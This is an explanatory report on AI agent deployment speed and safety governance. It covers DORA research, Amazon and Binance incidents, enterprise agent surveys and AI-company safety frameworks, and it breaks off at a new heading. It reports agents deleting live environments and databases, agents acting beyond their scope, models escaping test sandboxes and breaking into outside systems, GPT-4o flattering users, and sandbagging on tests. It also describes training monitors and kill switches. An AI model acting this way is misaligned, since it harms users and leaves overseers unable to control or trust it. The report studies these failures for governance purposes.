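The adoption team wants to launch the refund agent soon and keep changing it afterwards, but the security team expects every change to bring a new chance of failure. Over more than a decade of studying ordinary software, researchers have mostly found that teams that release changes more often don't have a higher failure rate, though AI coding tools have made that finding harder to rely on.

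### What DORA found

Most of the evidence comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that grew out of surveys begun in 2013 and has belonged to Google Cloud since 2018. It surveys thousands of people who build and run software. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) uses five measures, three of speed and two of instability:

| Measure | What it records | Type |
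|---|---|---|
| Lead time for changes | Time from a developer finishing a change to the change going live | Speed |
| Deployment frequency | How often the team releases | Speed |
| Failed deployment recovery time | Time to recover from a release that needs an immediate fix | Speed |
| Change fail rate | Share of releases that need an immediate fix | Instability |
| Rework rate | Share of releases that are unplanned and follow an incident | Instability |

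DORA has long argued that good teams do well on both speed and stability, and its 2025 report calls the trade-off between them a myth. The report sorted respondents into seven kinds of team, and the best two, which included nearly 40% of respondents, were both fast and stable. One explanation is that frequent releases are small. A team that releases once a year puts a year's work at risk each time, but if a small release breaks something, the team can find the change that caused it and undo it.

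One of DORA's examples doesn't fit its argument, though. DORA uses a group with 7% of respondents to show the danger of speed without stability, but elsewhere describes the same group as slow. Another 15% of respondents were in stable, fairly slow teams.

In *Accelerate* (2018), a book about the programme's early results, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim reported that teams needing approval from a manager or an outside board released more slowly, and that their releases failed about as often as other teams'. This weakens the case for a veto, though companies with more dangerous systems may require more approvals, which would hide some of the benefit of approvals. Even so, a security team that only reads a form and signs it probably prevents few failures.

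### Comparing teams with each other

DORA mostly compares different teams, while a manager who tells a team to speed up needs to know what will happen to that team. The two can differ, as these invented figures show:

| Team | Releases a month | Share that fail | Failures a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with good automated tests | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| A, after doubling its speed | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| B, with poor tests | 10 | 20% | 2 |
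| B, after doubling its speed | 20 | 25% | 5 |

The faster team had the lower fail rate both before and after the teams sped up, but each team's fail rate rose. DORA advises comparing an application with its own past, which would reveal this increase.

Team A also has more failures each month than Team B, because the failure rate is a share of releases and Team A releases more often. That may be fine if each failure delays customers by a few minutes. For software that pays out money, the company should measure how much money it loses to failures.

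Causation may also run the other way, since a team whose software rarely breaks can release often. The answers are also self-reported, and respondents may misjudge their own work. DORA cites an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which AI tools slowed developers by 19% while the developers believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

DORA publishes the assumptions about cause and effect in its models and describes its survey as a snapshot. It recruits respondents partly through blog posts, emails and social media, which probably brings in many people who already know its ideas.

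### AI and unstable releases

In 2024, DORA estimated that each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in delivery speed and a 7.2% rise in instability. The fall in speed surprised people who had expected AI to make delivery faster, and Kim called it an anomaly.

A year later the link with speed had turned positive, but people who used AI more still reported more instability. Google Cloud says this is because AI increases the number of changes, and teams without strong automated tests and quick feedback can't handle them. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that he wasn't surprised to see speed improve first, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

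DORA found no sign that AI adoption reduced the harm from unstable releases, which were still associated with worse products and more burnout. It was testing the argument that fast teams can fix failures quickly enough for customers not to mind.

The 2025 results are weak evidence about agents because 61% of respondents to DORA's June and July 2025 survey never used AI in a mode that let it act largely unsupervised. DORA's measure of adoption also combines how much people rely on AI, how readily they turn to it and how much they trust its output. People who trust the output more may check it less, so some of the instability could come from less checking rather than speed.

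DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) presents a method for costing AI and is not based on a new survey. DORA tells companies to expect a temporary dip in productivity and a period of instability when they adopt AI, partly because developers have to review more code. In its sample calculation, according to InfoQ (2026), the change fail rate rises from 5% to 6%, which costs $344,000 in downtime. That is 20% more failures per release. If the company also released 30% more often, its total failures would rise by 56% (1.2 × 1.3).

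### Records from software tools

Companies that sell tools to developers can count changes and failures without surveying anyone. Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes figures for 2026 in which AI raised the number of code changes merged per developer by 16% and the number of incidents per change by 243%. Together, these figures would mean about four times as many incidents per developer (1.162 × 3.427). But bugs per developer rose only 54%, so either the bugs became much more damaging or Faros counts bugs and incidents differently. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams, and companies like it gain customers when managers worry about such numbers.

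CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams, analysed 22 million test runs from August 2026. Confident Commit's *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026) reports that success rates on teams' main code had risen from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken code sooner, though most teams weren't releasing any faster. These signs of recovery fit DORA's prediction that the instability is temporary. But a failed test is a mistake that the company caught before release, so these figures are weak evidence of how often failures reach customers.

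According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), AI helped Spotify more than double the number of code changes it merged each month. The company responded by reviewing its controls, and it changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo releases.

### Amazon's outages

Amazon made 136,000 deployments a day in 2015, a figure that inspired DORA's researchers for years. It has since set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI coding tools every week. Two sets of outages led to a public argument about whether it had pushed AI too hard.

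The first was in mid-December 2025, when a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to calculate their costs was down for 13 hours. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper counted at least two outages linked to AI tools at AWS.

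Amazon replied on 20 February 2026 in a statement quoted in TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. Amazon acknowledged one outage, in one of 39 regions, and blamed "misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that no customer had asked about the outage. It neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything, but it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

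Then, in early March, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, asked staff to attend a weekly meeting that was normally optional. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes the Financial Times, which reported that the briefing note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes.

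The newspaper saw two versions of the document, and the reference to AI was missing from the later one, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). CNBC reported that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

Amazon disputed most of this. It told reporters that the meeting was routine, that AWS had no part in the incidents, and that it had not introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It said only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes another statement, in which Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should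 have.

The two accounts of the December outage are more compatible than they seem. Someone gave Kiro more access than it needed, and Kiro used that access to delete a system. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same, but an experienced engineer would probably have hesitated. Nolan describes a similar case in which Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, made a small setup mistake on a new laptop and his coding agent then erased a live database containing years of course records. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and blamed himself for letting the agent make and carry out changes without a check in between.

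The March outages are harder to judge because Amazon hasn't said what share of its changes involved AI. If half did, and AI made no difference to reliability, there would be a 31% chance that at least three of the four incidents involved AI, and the same chance that at most one did. So even if both sides agreed on how many incidents involved AI, they couldn't tell from that whether it had made the site less reliable.

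The usage target is still a concern. An engineer who has to use AI every week, and whose manager can see the usage figures, has little reason to decide that a task is too risky for it. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that some colleagues had become so reliant on AI that they no longer reviewed the code. The sign-off rule, if Amazon adopted it, would restore some of that checking but also give senior engineers more work. In a survey by Fastly, which sells internet infrastructure, nearly 30% of senior developers said fixing AI output already took up most of the time AI had saved them.

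### The Binance theft

Amazon's outages were accidents, but in late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3bn from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than 150 times the $40m lost at Amazon. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

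Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this tool, Binance's own, was the only new thing about the attack. The other steps didn't need AI. Segal thought it mattered that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did.

Attackers choose the easiest route available, so the tool was a danger even if hackers with months to prepare might have found another way in, perhaps through an employee's login. The governance failure was that an outsider could use a tool inside the company for their own purposes. A review before launch might have limited what the tool could reach, but someone also had to keep watching it afterwards.

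The theft is a good reason to treat every internal agent as something an attacker may one day control. For the refund agent, that means asking how much a thief could take by typing instructions directly into it. The theft is not evidence that deploying quickly is dangerous, because even if Binance had spent a year reviewing the tool, it could still have had too much access.

### Agents that exceed their scope

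Surveys suggest that smaller failures of this kind are common. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, which sells security for AI agents. Their organisations had at least 1,000 employees and were using or evaluating agents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of these organisations, and that 29% had suffered a measurable effect. About 36% had caught a near miss.

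Just over a third reported no known case, according to TechInformed. Surprisingly, only 1% weren't sure, even though 47% lacked a reliable list of their agents and 46% couldn't easily reconstruct what a particular agent had done in the previous 30 days. Some of the organisations that reported no case were probably not looking for one. Although 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 33% gave agents the minimum access for the job.

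The October 2026 survey on agents' permissions that Zorz reported was larger, with 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Three-quarters had seen at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter said an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported agents reaching data they shouldn't have seen or starting actions nobody had approved. While 84% said they could see how AI systems accessed data, only about half could audit every action their agents took.

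In the same survey, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before putting the right safeguards in place. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security vendor, says companies plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His point counts against the plan to launch the refund agent small and tighten it later. The caps have to be in place on the first day, because people will soon depend on whatever the agent can do.

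Some organisations may also have nobody monitoring their AI. In a Splunk survey of 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff, 38% said their organisation had no clear owner for this work (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*).

These surveys can't show that speed causes incidents, because they don't compare fast companies with slow ones. A study by Economist Enterprise (2026), which the data-security company Rubrik supported, comes closest to linking the two. In it, 90% of organisations said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate them, and 98% had already had a disruptive agent-related incident. The study therefore has few slower or incident-free organisations for comparison. The gap between that 98% and the 29% with a measurable effect in EMA's survey also suggests that respondents define an incident very differently.

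### When speed and security conflict

Speed can mean how quickly the retailer changes the refund agent's instructions, tests the new version and puts it live. It can also mean how quickly the retailer gives the agent more power, for example by raising the refund limit from $50 to $200 or letting it see more customer records. DORA's finding that speed and stability go together concerns the first kind of speed and provides little evidence about the second.

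Being able to change the agent quickly should mostly help the security team. Suppose fraudsters find a wording that makes the agent pay out its daily limit of $10,000. A team that can test and release a fix within a day loses $10,000. If every change must wait three weeks for committee approval, the company either loses up to $210,000 or switches the agent off and gives up about $115,000 in savings.

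Speed and safety conflict when deploying faster depends on skipping a check that only people can do. If senior engineers can properly review 100 changes a week and AI raises the number submitted from 80 to 120, the backlog grows by 20 a week. The engineers can let it grow, which annoys the adoption team, or spend a sixth less time on each change, which should worry the security team. Automated tests help because they can handle more changes at little extra cost. Error budgets also help because they slow a team down only after its failures exceed a set limit.

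The conflict is sharpest when a single failure is expensive and irreversible. Under Bezos's distinction between reversible and irreversible decisions, raising the refund agent's limits deserves more deliberation than changing its wording, even if both changes take five minutes.

### What a company could measure

A company could answer much of this question for itself by recording, for every change, whether AI helped write it, how large it was, who reviewed it and for how long, and whether it caused an incident and at what cost. It could then compare AI-assisted changes with others of similar size and importance. That comparison could still be misleading, because developers choose which tasks to give to AI.

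An experiment would be better. Amazon could require senior sign-off for a random half of the AI-assisted changes to its less critical systems and see whether those changes failed less often. To detect a difference between a 5% and a 6% failure rate, it would need about 8,200 changes in each group. Amazon could collect those quickly, but a retailer that released 20 changes a week would need nearly 16 years. The retailer could detect a difference between 5% and 10% in about 43 weeks.

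Neither company would see enough rare disasters to measure how often they happen. Instead, as with the fake complaints in the clerks' queue, they could plant faults, such as a change that quietly removes the refund cap, and record how many get past the reviewers, first at the normal pace and then with twice as many changes. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted faults at the normal pace and 11 of 20 at the faster one, the company learns how much worse review gets at the faster pace before a fraudster exploits a real fault.

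## Who can stop a model inside an AI company

Before the retailer can build a refund agent, an AI company has to decide that the agent's underlying model is safe to release. The adoption team at such a company isn't a separate department, because most of the staff work on the product. The safety team handles risk by testing models for dangerous abilities or behaviour and working to prevent harm. The largest developers have each published a safety framework, a set of rules on which model abilities trigger which safeguards and who decides.

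### OpenAI's advisers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In general, a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.

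Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders from different departments. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a report on the planned safeguards and the risk that would remain. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. The chief executive or their designee then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

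OpenAI explicitly ruled out a veto for the group. The group advises leadership, which can decide without it because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Leadership also appoints the members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who has the last word within the group. The procedure looks much like business ownership of the refund agent, since both involve a written finding and a named person who accepts the risk.

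OpenAI's board, one level higher, can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could order safeguards or halt a release even when a model was within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its weakness is that it depends on management for information. Officials had the authority to stop the Challenger launch and would have used it, but nobody told them about the problem with the shuttle's seals.

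### Rules the company can rewrite

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at 50 deaths or $1bn in losses from one incident. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. This resembles a risk acceptance that lapses when the model changes. The document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework on who makes the decision.

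The Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but leadership has the final say, as it does on launches. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower a safeguard if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without one. OpenAI would have to confirm that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A similar rule at a retailer would let the adoption team loosen the refund agent's error budget whenever a competitor launched something riskier.

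*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a model that reached the Critical threshold. The 2025 framework did say that OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that its Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Eleven days later it had tightened security around Astra and was holding back its largest planned training run, but some Astra training continued, and OpenAI had not yet carried out its plan to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was Critical and discussed the safeguards needed to release it.

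A literal reading of "halt further development" would have required OpenAI to stop all of Astra's training until the safeguards were written down. OpenAI could reply that it was specifying them as it went, and that the training it allowed met the new standard. Both readings are defensible, which is a problem when a company interprets its own threshold. OpenAI was at least cautious in classing Astra as possibly Critical because it could not rule that out, rather than waiting for proof.

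### Stopping a model in training

A launch review cannot stop a model that causes harm during training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then wrote stop rules for training as well.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the first of these works. If monitoring software detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike Thiokol's engineers on the night before the Challenger launch, they don't have to prove danger. The monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models consume.

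The rule had an early test on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a network flaw to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. If the alert belonged to the most urgent class, staff missed their deadline by about two hours.

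OpenAI now has a central system, Control Room, that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It acts on the computing infrastructure, so it can stop a model even if the researcher hasn't written a stop function into their program. If Control Room fails, output from the most capable models stops. Like a refund cap in the payment system, Control Room works whatever the model does, but someone still has to order the halt.

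OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also describes a safety review before staff can use a research model, and another before public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits stronger evidence requirements slow its releases. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage. It makes the final decision on some narrower questions, such as whether an ambiguous case falls under the Preparedness Framework and, when staff disagree, whether to make a safety incident public.

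OpenAI wants written arguments as well as alarms for training runs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, it argued that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It hopes these documents will become full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but calls that an aspiration.

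### Whom safety staff report to

OpenAI changed its reporting lines in July, the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, and its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over his role. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) called the change a merger of the two functions and described Heidecke's exit as one of a long series of safety departures. According to *Un départ stratégique secoue l'équipe sécurité d'OpenAI* (24matins, 2026), the purpose was to involve safety earlier in a model's development.

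The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

There is a good case for putting safety staff inside research. The head of research controls the timetable and the computers, and a safety team with direct access to that person can change a model while changes are still easy. Microsoft assigned security advisers to its projects at the planning stage for much the same reason, but those advisers belonged to a central security team. A safety researcher who must take objections to the executive who promised the model by a certain date is in the position of NASA's safety staff, whose jobs depended on the programmes they were checking. A small study of bank risk officers by Aebi and colleagues also favoured having them report to the board.

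### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave its safety side more formal power. Under the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" together decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They had to share their decision and the evidence with the board before going ahead. Since both had to agree, the officer in effect held a veto. But Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in October 2024, is also a co-founder of the company and its chief science officer.

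Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause training on its own if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In exchange, it promised to publish regular risk reports and to have outsiders review some of them. The new version also separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take.

The board oversees Anthropic's executives, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group with no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose a majority of the directors. The Trust sees the safety evidence, and the company consults it on changes to the policy. It can't stop a model directly, but it can choose directors who would. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without its consent.

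### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is the closest equivalent to Microsoft's release gate. Under the February 2025 version, a model that reached one of the framework's "critical capability levels" could go on general release only after an internal governance body judged its written safety case adequate. Google named several such bodies, made up of its own employees, including a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

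Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, committed the company to stop developing a model that reached the framework's critical risk level and could not be made safer. Senior managers reviewed the evidence and decided which level applied. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so the board could hardly overrule him.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, preferred numbers. Its August 2025 framework allowed a release if, among other things, the model lied less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. Like an error budget, this is easy to check and hard to argue with, but xAI chose both the test and the pass mark.

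| Company | Who makes the final decision | Type of arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, releases | Chief executive or a delegate | Advice, with a veto for the board |
| OpenAI, alarms in training | Staff on call, who must pause if in doubt | Threshold |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Threshold, with a veto for the officer under the 2025 policy |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | Threshold, with a veto for the reviewers |
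| Meta | Senior managers | Threshold that managers apply |
| xAI | Management | Numerical threshold |

### What an ordinary company doesn't face

The retailer's chief executive can judge fairly between the head of customer service and the CISO because the refund agent is one project among many. An AI company's chief executive has staked the business on the next model and has usually told investors so. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for having two advocates argue opposing sides depends on a judge who belongs to neither side, and at an AI company the first such person up the chain of command is a board member.

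The retailer would also bear its own $40m loss, whereas much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, such as the victims of a cyberattack. Suppose that a release would earn an AI company $5bn and could cause $500bn of damage, but that the company could pay at most $100bn before going bankrupt (these figures are invented). The release would be worthwhile for society only if the chance of disaster were below 1%, but it would be worthwhile for the company up to 5%. Even an honest chief executive who looked only at the company's accounts would therefore accept up to five times the risk that is worthwhile for society.

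The evidence is weaker as well. A retailer can count the wrong refunds its agent has paid, but an AI company has to estimate the risk of biological attacks that haven't happened. OpenAI treats its own tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to get more out of it. Unlike a refund agent's payment records, which stay the same when someone audits them, test results may also be distorted by "sandbagging", in which a model does worse on tests than it would in real use. OpenAI lists this as a problem to study.

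The company that wants to release a model also runs most of the tests on it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group may ask for an independent opinion but doesn't have to, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls traditional risk management a useful framework for frontier AI risks. But risk management at banks has long relied on regulators who can examine the banks' financial records.

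### Outside checks

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1m for each violation. The law gives no official the power to approve a model, so its main effect is to make a company's voluntary rules legally enforceable, though the company can still write modest ones. The state has other means too. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

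Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define who is responsible for risks at each level of the company, to give those people enough resources, and not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. OpenAI has given the oversight role for Europe to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act, which the code is based on, applies to all three companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it, and to fine a developer that refuses.

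SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks when they report a danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The company may not retaliate, and it must provide an anonymous channel for such reports and pass them on to its directors. An engineer in another department who finds the same danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly protects reports of lawbreaking.

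That list of protected recipients does not include outside experts, although safety staff often consult them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote the letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* after OpenAI fired them from its safety and alignment staff in October 2026. In it, they told the board's safety committee that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked for clear rules on working with outside organisations.

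On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its safety work from inside the company. The pilot is narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

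Outsiders' reports can still have an effect. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how Anthropic was using AI to develop its models faster. According to NPR, the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own, and some people in the field called for new regulation.

An assessor invited in by an AI company can publish an opinion but can't order the company to do anything, and depends on the company for access to internal evidence. This falls short of what bank regulators mean by effective challenge, which calls for challengers with the standing to get a model changed.

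### Why executives keep the last word

Part of the companies' case is that an advisory group with a veto could stop a release just by asking for one more study, the kind of delay OpenAI ruled out with its line about filibusters. Executives also weigh things that a safety group has no duty to consider, such as the good a model might do in medicine or in defending computer systems, and they control the budget for safeguards.

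The other part is competition. Defending Anthropic's February rewrite, Kaplan told TIME magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while others carried on. Suppose a careful company's release carries a 1% chance of disaster and a careless rival's carries 2%. If the careful company holds back and the rival fills the gap more than half the time, the pause increases the overall risk of disaster.

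This argument works only if the careful company's release would have kept the rival's off the market, and only if the rival is worse. AI companies usually release models whatever their competitors do, so a second release usually adds its risk to the first. Every company can also believe that its rivals are worse. In its policy proposals, OpenAI says it will push for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop". Such an agreement would address the worry about rivals, but it would not settle whether the chief executive or the safety team should decide that a particular model is ready.

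## When safety staff and launch plans collided at AI companies

Executives have made the final decision in nearly every publicly known safety dispute at an AI company. Before 2026 they usually went ahead with their plans. Since then they have also shelved a product, withheld a finished model and paused training. Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, partly because its former employees often talk to reporters and partly because it now publishes accounts of its own incidents. Outsiders know much less about how its rivals settle such disputes.

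### A test that skipped the safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint safety board to approve major releases built on OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without asking the board. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

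OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, according to a 2025 account in the Wall Street Journal. An employee mentioned it to one of them on the way out of a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not brought it up. Altman had also told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

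In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her board seat. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it was not due to concerns about product safety. Toner has since said that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

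The joint board came closer to holding a veto than any other safety group in these disputes, but Microsoft bypassed it by not asking for its approval. Nothing in Bing's software required the board's consent. A security team that issues the refund agent's login would be harder to bypass.

### GPT-4o, twice

OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that safety staff had felt pressure to finish their tests for catastrophic risks in a single week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that staff had completed the tests but the company was rethinking its approach.

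The Wall Street Journal later reported that a further analysis, finished after the launch, found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standard allowed. OpenAI's published assessment in August rated the risk from persuasion "medium", the highest rating its rules permitted for a release, so the model passed in the company's final assessment. Staff objected to the order of events, since a test has little chance of stopping a launch after guests have been told the date.

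Eleven months later, OpenAI was preparing an update to the same model. The update did well in automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI publicly called the launch the wrong decision and admitted that it had no test for flattery. It promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

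Testers' impressions are weak evidence, and a company that acted on all of them would release very little. As an invented example, suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers complain about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. A complaint then raises the chance of a fault from 5% to about 17%, which is enough to justify another week of checks but not to cancel the update. OpenAI had both the complaint and the trial results, and it trusted the results because they were numerical.

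OpenAI reversed this mistake within days, as Bezos would recommend, and supporters of speed can fairly cite that. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and the company could not take back advice the flattering version had already given. It acknowledged that such behaviour could affect users' mental health or encourage them to take risks.

### Teams that lost ground

A safety team can also lose without anyone overruling it. In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing that share.

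Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned two days after the GPT-4o announcement. He wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The company then dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups, and Leike went to Anthropic.

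In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its mission alignment team, whose six or seven members explained the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI called the change a routine reorganisation and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist. This is a much weaker case than Leike's, because the team did not test models and nobody has reported a launch that it opposed.

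Achiam had also left by August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* lists three other recent departures: Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety; Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Axios doesn't tie any of these departures to a particular launch.

Departures can still put pressure on a company because AI researchers are scarce. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its work that summer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the same scarcity to put pressure on rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he finds that those companies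 soon take more interest in it.

Which way this pressure works depends on what researchers want. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless its chief executive returned. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. The signatories said every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

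### Products that never launched

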